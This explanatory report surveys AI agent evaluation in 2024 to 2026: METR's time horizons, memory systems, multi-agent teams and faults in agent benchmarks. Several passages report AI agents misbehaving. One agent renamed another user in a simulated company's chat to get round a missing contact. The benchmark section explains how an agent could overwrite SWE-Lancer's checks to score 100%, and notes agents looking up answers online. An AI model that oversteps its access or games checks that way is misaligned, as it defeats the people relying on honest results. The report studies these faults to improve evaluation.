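Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Most were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

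They then ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted this formula to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

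| Model | 50% horizon | HCAST tasks passed | RE-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 18.2 min | 38% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 29.0 min | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 54% | 7% |

All five models passed at least 98% of the tasks that take people seconds, so the differences between them come from the longer tasks. To pass a RE-Bench task, an agent had to match the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. The 2024 models rarely did, while o3, released in 2025, did so 40% of the time.

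The estimates are less precise than their decimals suggest. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from about 4 to 18 minutes. The setup also differed between models. Most ran in a simple scaffold that carried out one command at a time. o1 struggled to use tools in that scaffold, so the researchers gave it another, in which the model proposes six actions, scores each twice and takes the best. They spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time getting good results from o1, a similar amount on the June Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much less on the others. More effort might have raised the other models' scores.

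More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a Google software engineer would be paid for the same work, so money was not the constraint on task length.

### How fast the horizon grew

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, revised the tasks, bringing the total to 228, and moved the tests to different software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from about nine minutes to five, and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. o3's rose from 94 minutes to 121. (The 94 comes from METR's list of original estimates; the paper gives 110.) A horizon therefore means little unless one knows which set of tasks it came from.

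The revision also changed the estimated speed of progress, measured by how long the horizon of the leading models took to double:

| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row are equal partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their original estimates. Kwa and colleagues estimate a similar figure of 207 days for 2019 onward, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

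A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. The last row includes models from 2025, but progress within 2024 was similarly fast. From Claude 3 Opus in March to o1 in December, the horizon on the original tasks grew sixfold, doubling about every three and a half months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues also think training models to act over many steps could explain it, but warn that this may have been a one-time gain. They are not sure the trend changed at all, because their data include only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025. The longer trend is based on more models, but it also depends on a few early ones, such as GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds.

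### A half-life for agents

An agent that succeeds half the time is of limited use to someone who can't check its work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple way to work out how much shorter the tasks must be for higher success rates. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves with every further h minutes, as the number of undecayed atoms does in a radioactive sample:

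P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the half-life. For any other success rate q, the horizon is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5). An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds, and a 99.9% horizon of about five seconds.

The model also explains why an agent is less likely to finish a two-day job than a one-day job. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

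Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a wider gap than the factor of 3.1 given by Ord's formula. The best model in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and Ord considers the difference from his formula within the margin of error. He also thinks his curve fits the data about as well as METR's with one fitted number instead of two, but he judged this by eye and asked for a formal test.

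The choice of curve matters little near 50% and a great deal further away. The table compares the half-life model with METR's formula for an agent with a 60-minute horizon, if β is such that the 80% horizon is five times shorter:

| | Half-life model | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Success on a two-hour task | 25% | 36% |
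| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 23% |

METR's formula makes the agent less dependable on short tasks but gives it a better chance on long ones.

Differences between tasks could produce this pattern even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would be 50% at a task length of about 45 minutes and 80% at about 10 minutes, so the two lengths differ by a factor of 4.5. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5's results varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass^k scores on τ-bench also suggest a mixture of tasks that the agent finds easy and hard.

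People's success rates also fell more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would have put their success rate at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes, which would be an important difference. However, averaging strong and weak testers together could produce the same curve. The testers' low success rate on the shorter tasks was also partly due to METR's pay scheme, which encouraged them to give up early on a task and start another.

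### What ended the runs

Kwa and colleagues also read a random sample of failed runs by the November 2023 GPT-4 and by o1, and recorded the main cause of each failure:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or submitting too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
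| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repeated actions from 12 to 2 is the clearest sign of progress. Models from GPT-4o onward recovered from their mistakes more often. In one run, the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, made several bad repairs, and then fixed the problem by rewriting the whole file.

The increase in early endings, where the agent often submitted an answer before looking at all the files it needed, is harder to interpret. o1 solved the easier tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and a larger share of failures from one cause doesn't mean that o1 was more prone to it. The researchers also say the increase may have been a quirk of o1.

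Agents were also slow to look for readily available information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a document that explained how to use a piece of software, but even agents that eventually succeeded usually guessed the commands first and opened the document only after an error. In another, agents had to open a file in an unknown text format. They tried one format after another and never ran the standard command that would have identified the right one.

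#### Messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The instructions are clear, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt. To estimate how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2, and none had more than 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15.

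Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points from what the task's length would predict. The researchers had chosen features they expected to cause trouble for current models, which may exaggerate the effect. But agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness therefore doesn't seem to have slowed progress, at least across the narrow range that METR could test.

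None of METR's tasks involved working with anyone else. The benchmark *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, December 2024) tested this in a simulated software company with its own code, shared files, project tracker and chat system, where language models played the agent's colleagues. Its 175 tasks came from software engineering, project management, human resources, finance and administration. An agent might have to find a document, ask a colleague about a missing detail and then update a spreadsheet. Agents received partial credit for reaching checkpoints.

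The best agent in the first results, which used the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the tasks. GPT-4o completed less than 9%. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work, which most people would find easier. Some failures were social, such as when an agent asked a colleague a sensible question, received a useful answer and did not follow it up. In one run, the agent could not find the right person in the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

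The 24% result suggests that o1's 39-minute time horizon would not have applied to an ordinary office job. The result can't itself be converted into a time horizon, because the researchers did not time people on these tasks. But an agent that could write code that would take a person an hour might still fail at a short task that depended on a colleague's reply.

### What a horizon does not mean

The 39-minute horizon for o1 describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, not how long o1 worked. Agents typically finish a task several times faster than a person does. METR would not count a long series of unrelated problems as a long task, because a team could split them up. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

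The human times come from people who were new to the work. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues timed both outside contractors and the code's maintainers on a few real issues from their own project. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models of 2024 failed at it in about 30 attempts. If the same ratio held in general, o1's horizon would correspond to only two to eight minutes of work by someone who knew the project. A few issues from one project can't establish that, but they show why it is safer to treat the horizon as a measure of what a new freelancer could do.

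The way human task times are measured can also change the apparent trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to SWE-bench Verified, they got a horizon of 51 minutes for o1 and 6 minutes for GPT-4o. The task lengths were programmers' estimates of how long each fix would take someone already familiar with the code. On this test, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. That rate is probably inflated, because the estimates were too low for easy tasks. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes that were estimated to take less than 15. Underestimating the length of easy tasks shortens the measured horizons of weak models, which makes the trend look steeper.

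The horizon also applies only to software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

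### The statistical critique

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, the same for all models, that could bend but never go down:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

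The fitted curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, human time hardly predicts how hard a task is for a model, so a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon considerably. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters especially for 2024 because GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have horizons in the flat range, so the rise from 9 minutes to 29 may represent a smaller improvement than it seems. Nguyen and Fithian do not explain why the curve is flat. One possible reason is that the recorded lengths of the 5-to-15-minute tasks partly measure reading time. METR's recordings show that its human testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on these tasks reading the instructions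 or working out how to submit.

The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's formula did, on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts were far from independent. A model got the same result every time on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected under METR's assumptions. A fifth or sixth attempt at the same task therefore adds less information than it would if the attempts were independent.

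They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability α on a suitable scale, without converting it into minutes, their chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to rank the models well and to show roughly how far apart they are. Its values in minutes are less reliable, particularly for models from 2023 and 2024.

### Beyond 16 hours

By early 2026, the measurement problem had shifted from short tasks to long ones. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks around that length, including some that the model fails. Its January 2026 set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured human times rather than estimates. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. In May 2026, on the day it added an early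 version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to make because people have to spend days on each one, and a program often can't judge the result. High success rates are also hard to measure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more short tasks with almost no faults. If one task in a hundred were broken, a model that never failed on the others would score only 99%.

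Figures from real work are one alternative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how agents were doing on tasks assigned by the company's own researchers. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

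Taken at face value, 46% implies a horizon of roughly three hours, far below 16. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's tasks come from a large, unfamiliar body of code and have no simple scoring program. Its researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and they may have held back those they expected an agent to fail, or delegated only those they found hard themselves. It is also difficult to decide what counts as success in real work. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI required a person to step in, and the company's charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

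## Did memory systems and teams of agents extend what one model could do?

A task that takes a person several hours can fill an agent's context window long before the agent finishes. The model also retains nothing from one session to the next. In 2024 developers tried to get around these limits with longer context windows, notes stored outside the model, and teams of agents in which each agent had its own window.

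Memory systems and teams of agents both helped somewhat. GPT-4o correctly answered 87% of questions about a user's past conversations when given only the relevant conversations, but 61% when it had to find them in a long history. Teams of agents did about as well as the year's other leading systems. Later evidence suggests that their advantage over a single agent comes largely from using more computation, and that it is greatest on work that divides into separate parts.

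### A million tokens and one planted sentence

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists a context window of 8,000 tokens for the original GPT-4, enough for about 140 short messages, and 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro (Pichai and Hassabis, *Our next-generation model*), which handled 128,000 tokens as standard and up to a million for a limited group of testers. A million tokens can hold more than 700,000 words or 11 hours of audio, and Google had tried ten million in research. Long windows require a lot of computation because a standard language model compares every token with every other, so a text 31 times as long needs nearly 1,000 times as many comparisons.

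Google's main evidence that the model could use all this text was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks about it. Gemini found the sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is easy. In its version, the hidden sentence gives the "special magic number" for some word, and the question asks for that number in almost the same words. Nothing else in the document looks similar, so the model only has to match the wording.

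An agent's context is usually messier. After forty train searches, it may contain forty similar fares, with only the latest still on sale. RULER's 13 tasks are closer to this. Some include many similar needles or require the model to find several at once. In others, the model must follow a chain such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and list every variable with that value, find the most common words in a long list, or answer a question from one relevant paragraph among many irrelevant ones.

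The researchers set a pass mark of 85.6%, which was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model, on texts of 4,000 tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the longest text on which it beat that mark. These are six of the 17 models they tested:

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 94.4% |
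| GPT-4, long-context version | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1 million | 16,000 | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 65.0% |

Gemini was far ahead, but the test stopped at 128,000 tokens, so it did not measure performance across the rest of Gemini's window. The effective lengths are less exact than they look, since GPT-4 fell only 4.4 points short of the passing score at 128,000 tokens. LWM failed at every length because its scores were low even on short texts, although it lost far fewer points than Qwen2 as the texts grew.

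Hsieh and colleagues looked more closely at the errors of Yi-34B, which has an advertised window of 200,000 tokens. When they filled a text of 256,000 tokens with similar needles, the model's accuracy fell by about 40 points, and it often returned a number near the right one. On a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt. The researchers concede that they could not check whether these artificial tasks predict performance on real documents.

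*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used more natural material. Its 500 questions are about a user's past conversations with an assistant, in which facts often come up in passing. For example, a user asking for help with car insurance reveals that they have just bought a car. Some questions require the model to combine several conversations, work out dates or notice that a fact has changed. Thirty are about things the user never mentioned, and the right answer is that the assistant doesn't know.

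GPT-4o scored 87.0% when it read only the relevant conversations and 60.6% when it read the whole history of about 115,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, below the 45.4% scored by the much smaller 8B version. When GPT-4o took notes on the conversations before answering, its score on the full history rose only to 64.0%.

### Notes outside the model

Another approach is to keep the context short and store everything else in a database. MemGPT, from the University of California, Berkeley, took the idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its large disk. Suppose someone books all their train journeys through such an agent for a year:

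1. **Write.** In March the user mentions a railcard that is valid until August. The model calls a function that adds this to a short block of key facts, which always stays in the context. The software also saves every message to a database.
2. **Index.** The software makes the saved messages searchable, so that a later query can find them.
3. **Summarise.** When the context is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning, and the model can save anything important. When the context is full, the software removes the oldest messages, perhaps half a window's worth. It then writes a new summary from those messages and the previous summary.
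4. **Retrieve.** In June the user asks for the same hotel as last time. The model searches the database and gets the results one page at a time, so that they can't overflow the context. It can run another search before it replies.
5. **Update.** In September the railcard has expired, and the model changes the note.

The third step loses information each time it runs. By the fifth summary, whatever remains of the first messages has been shortened five times, so the system also needs the database.

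Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about details from five earlier chats. GPT-4 Turbo answered 93.4% correctly with MemGPT and 35.3% without it. This comparison favors MemGPT, because the model without it saw only a summary of the chats. The full chats would have fitted in GPT-4 Turbo's context window, which was about 40 times larger than needed. Each chat had about a dozen messages, so all five came to about 3,000 tokens at the researchers' estimate of 50 tokens per message. The result shows that searching the full record works better than relying on a summary, but it doesn't show that searching works better than reading the whole record.

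Wu and colleagues made that second comparison with commercial products in August 2024, using 97 questions and histories about a tenth as long as in their main test. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it read the full history, 57.7% through ChatGPT's memory feature, and 33.0% through Coze, another assistant that stores facts about its users. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to record facts that the user mentioned only indirectly. ChatGPT scored higher with the smaller GPT-4o mini (71.1%), so a stronger model didn't necessarily make the memory feature work better, though the sample is small.

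External memory was therefore a poor substitute for rereading the history when it fitted in the context window. It was useful when the history was too long, as in the 1.5-million-token version of LongMemEval, or when rereading cost too much. Wu and colleagues found that storing whole exchanges worked better overall than reducing them to separate facts, and that adding those facts to the index as extra search terms improved accuracy by 5.4%. Even when the search found all the right passages, the way the model read them could change its accuracy by ten points.

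By 2026, long-running agents could hardly work without such methods. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for everyday requests that summarises long web pages, passes only short answers and files from one subtask to the next, and compresses its history when the context is 90% full. The researchers removed other parts of the system to measure their value, but always left the memory on because without it the context overflowed or the agent lost track of its work and could not finish.

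#### Why notes are not learning

In the notation for the agent loop, the model chooses its action according to π_θ(a_t | c_t), where θ stands for its parameters and c_t for the context it reads. A memory system's notes change c_t, but the model itself learns only when θ changes. Training changes θ, but ordinary use of the agents of 2024 did not.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), considers this the main reason language models could not replace employees. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next student. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel found a similar weakness in summaries when he worked with Claude Code, which would sometimes undo an earlier improvement they had made together because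 the summary left out the reason for it.

Models could learn some skills from text placed in their context. With a grammar manual in its context, Gemini 1.5 Pro translated from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same manual. But it needed the manual in its context every time it translated.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that reinforcement learning from feedback on the job could resemble the way people learn. Greenblatt thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but considered these differences of degree. Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning on the job usually held agents back, since they could not yet match what a person did in three hours of software engineering.

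That seems right for most of the failures in METR's tests, where agents gave up early or reasoned badly. Patel's argument applies better to long-term employment. An agent that remembers nothing from earlier sessions is always like METR's outside contractors, who were much slower than a project's own maintainers.

### Magentic-One and its orchestrator

A team gets around the context window differently, because each agent reads only what its part of the work requires. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that Microsoft released in November 2024. An agent called the Orchestrator directs four others. One operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code, and the fourth, an ordinary program, runs the code.

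One of its test questions asks which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The Orchestrator starts a task ledger that lists the facts it has, the facts to look up (the birthplaces), the facts to work out (the distances) and any educated guesses. It then adds a plan, such as having the browsing agent collect the cities and their coordinates and the coding agent write a program to compare them.

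Before each step, the Orchestrator fills in a second ledger by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give it. A counter goes up when the team repeats itself or stalls. If the counter passes two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, revises the facts and the plan, and has every agent clear its context and start again.

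With GPT-4o in every role that needed a model, the team scored 32.3% on the GAIA test of research questions. Using o1-preview for planning and coding raised this to 38.0%, close to the leading entry's 40.5%. On WebArena it completed 32.8% of tasks, fewer than WebPilot, another multi-agent system (37.2%), and far fewer than the commercial agent Jace.AI (57.1%). Unlike most of its rivals, the same team ran on all the benchmarks with hardly any changes. It compared better with them on hard tasks than on easy ones. The researchers suspect that coordination adds a fixed overhead, which is worthwhile over many steps but creates extra chances for error in a short task.

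They also tested the team with parts removed. Performance fell by 31% without the ledgers, and by 21% to 39% when one specialist was removed, depending on which one. This shows that the team needed its ledgers and tools, but not that the work needed a team, because removing the browsing agent also removes the browser. A single agent with the same browser, files and code might have done as well.

Some evidence supports dividing the tools among agents. Fourney and colleagues argue that choosing one of four agents is easier than choosing among dozens of actions. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, gave ten later models the tools for search, coding, reasoning and customer service at once. On average, each model lost between 7% and 31% of the score it had achieved with only the tools for the task. But the larger set sometimes helped. Claude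 Sonnet 4.5 did better on search questions because it could use tools meant for other work.

### Debate and independent attempts

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Sibyl, which used a jury of debating agents, scored 34.6% on GAIA with GPT-4o. That is within the margin of error of Magentic-One's score with the same model.

Debate can correct a mistake that one agent spots, but it can also spread mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents estimating the probabilities of events. In one case, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents drifted to a midpoint while trying to agree. In a third, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones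 had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

Independent attempts avoid this kind of pressure because no agent sees the others' answers. A majority vote works well on mathematics questions with short answers, but two agents rarely produce the same report or program, so someone has to judge which is best. Li and colleagues found that more attempts raised the chance that at least one was right, but that models often failed to pick it out, a problem they call the verification gap.

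### Why teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems for running teams of agents and noted that their gains over single agents were often minimal. The paper's final version covers more than 1,600 records of team runs. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 of these records. The people who applied this list agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

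The teams' failures fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. Single agents also repeat steps, ignore instructions and submit work without checking it, but other failures, such as disregarding another agent's report, can happen only in a team.

Delegation often caused trouble. FutureSearch's agents had sent one another vague requests, and developers at Anthropic had the same problem in 2025. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that told its helpers only to research the semiconductor shortage. One helper looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others did the same work on current supply chains. Early versions also started 50 helpers for a simple query. The developers reduced these problems by telling the lead agent to give each helper an objective, an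 output format, suggested sources and clear boundaries. They also told it how many helpers to use for each kind of question.

Teams whose agents work for different people have further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private information. These agents have no shared history to lose, but one may never discover that another has the ability it needs.

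### The same budget for one agent

A team usually does more computation than one agent, so a fair test would give both the same amount, but the best-known comparisons don't. Fourney and colleagues compared Magentic-One with systems that had different tools and used unknown amounts of computation. Anthropic found that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the helpers, beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on its internal research questions, but did not report how many tokens each side used. In Anthropic's general data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

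Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to using enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. It also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

A single agent might not have used the extra tokens equally well. Li and colleagues told agents to continue whenever they tried to finish, until they reached a set token limit. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. Agents sometimes got a question right with a low limit and wrong with a higher one, partly because the accumulated history interfered with their reasoning. An agent that planned for a long run might do better than one forced to continue after it had finished. Still, giving a single agent more tokens risks either this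 plateau or, if it makes several attempts, the verification gap.

Dividing the work also reduces rereading. A model rereads its whole context on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, one agent taking 100 turns reads about 5 million tokens, while ten agents taking ten turns each together read about 550,000. Developers can store some of the computation so that rereading takes less of it. But in practice teams use more tokens than a single agent, because they search more widely and sometimes duplicate work.

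The gains therefore depend on whether the work can be split into independent parts. Anthropic gave the example of finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its helpers and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed. Running helpers and tools in parallel also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Anthropic advised against using teams for most coding, where the parts depend on one another. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 still did better as a team than as a single agent on BrowseComp, a search benchmark.

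A single agent can get some of the benefit of a team by splitting up a task or checking its own work. On the 104 tasks that Zheng and colleagues used, their agent scored 0.771 out of 1 when it worked straight through, taking 28 minutes on average. When it first split each task into subtasks and did them in order, it scored 0.804 and took 38 minutes. Checking the finished work instead gave the same improvement and added only two minutes. Doing both raised the score to 0.821 and the average time to 54 minutes.

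### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a team of 10,000 OpenAI agents, running on an unreleased model, found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI started the effort on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that two other Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars".

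According to an OpenAI statement that Willison quotes, the agents reached their solution in about 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 worked throughout, each wrote about 13 million tokens on average, and one agent writing at that speed would have needed about a century to write all 130 billion. The agents appear to have spent most of their time working separately, since they wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent.

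We can't tell from these figures how much the agents gained from working together, or whether a few hundred would have been enough. The model was also far stronger than anything available in 2024, so a team of the same size built on GPT-4o would probably have produced a vast number of wrong proofs. But the problem suited a large team, because agents could explore many approaches at once and a computer could check whether the final proof was right. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

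## How far can the agent test scores of 2024 be trusted?

Nearly all the agent tests of 2024 had faults that raised or lowered scores. The scores are still good evidence of large differences between systems, but poor evidence of differences of a few points or of how much of a job an agent could do.

Three studies looked for faults across many tests. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 agent benchmarks and reran several leading agents. A year later, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* turned known faults into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven of the ten, an agent could pass some tasks without the skill being tested or fail them despite having it. The checker could misjudge results in seven, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. In October 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*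 team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The models date from 2025, but several of the benchmarks also produced the 2024 scores.

### Why a score can be too high

**Contamination.** A model's training data may include the answers, as it did for some later models with SWE-bench. An agent with web access can also look them up during the test. The leaderboard team found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent got the answer from an online copy of the dataset or a research paper.

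**Faulty checks.** SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, kept its checking programs in a password-protected archive. The checklist showed that an agent could overwrite them without the password, substitute a check that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, varied the numbers it fed to each program but not the shape of the data, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. τ-bench, which gave credit for doing nothing, had a similar fault.

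**Tuning to the test.** A developer who can see every task can build the solutions into the agent. The usual protection is a held-out set of tasks that developers don't see. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more these tasks must differ from the public ones, so a test of general web skill needs unfamiliar kinds of task. Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, including those whose designers had just planned one. Seven had none and no plans for one.

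STeP, the leading agent on WebArena at the time, scored 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent, using routines written for the benchmark's own tasks. To open a forum user's profile, for example, it added "/user/" and the name to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format. This design was reasonable for STeP's developers, who were studying how to combine fixed routines, but it made the leaderboard misleading for anyone choosing a web agent.

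Publishing only an agent's best run inflates its score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, collecting 60,000 attempts. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 23.9%, but a developer who published only its best run could have claimed 26.4%. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts passes raises scores far more. Another agent's score rose from 34.4% with one attempt to 52.9% with five.

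In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues saw signs that developers had selected results that made their agents look better. Many published scores were higher than the best of the team's five reruns, while some of the simple systems used for comparison did better in every rerun than the developers had reported. Differences in set-up could also explain these gaps, because there was little agreement on how to run the tests. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, lacks example tests for three of them. Some teams dropped those three, another wrote the missing tests, and a public leaderboard ranked all the results together. The developers of STeP and of LATS, a coding agent, had also marked some wrong results as correct.

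Few teams repeated their runs, partly because of the expense. SWE-agent capped spending at $4 per task, so one pass through the full SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000.

### Why a score can be too low

A model can score far below its ability when its scaffold is weak. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to a post by the leaderboard team, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold, so which scaffold works better can depend on the model.

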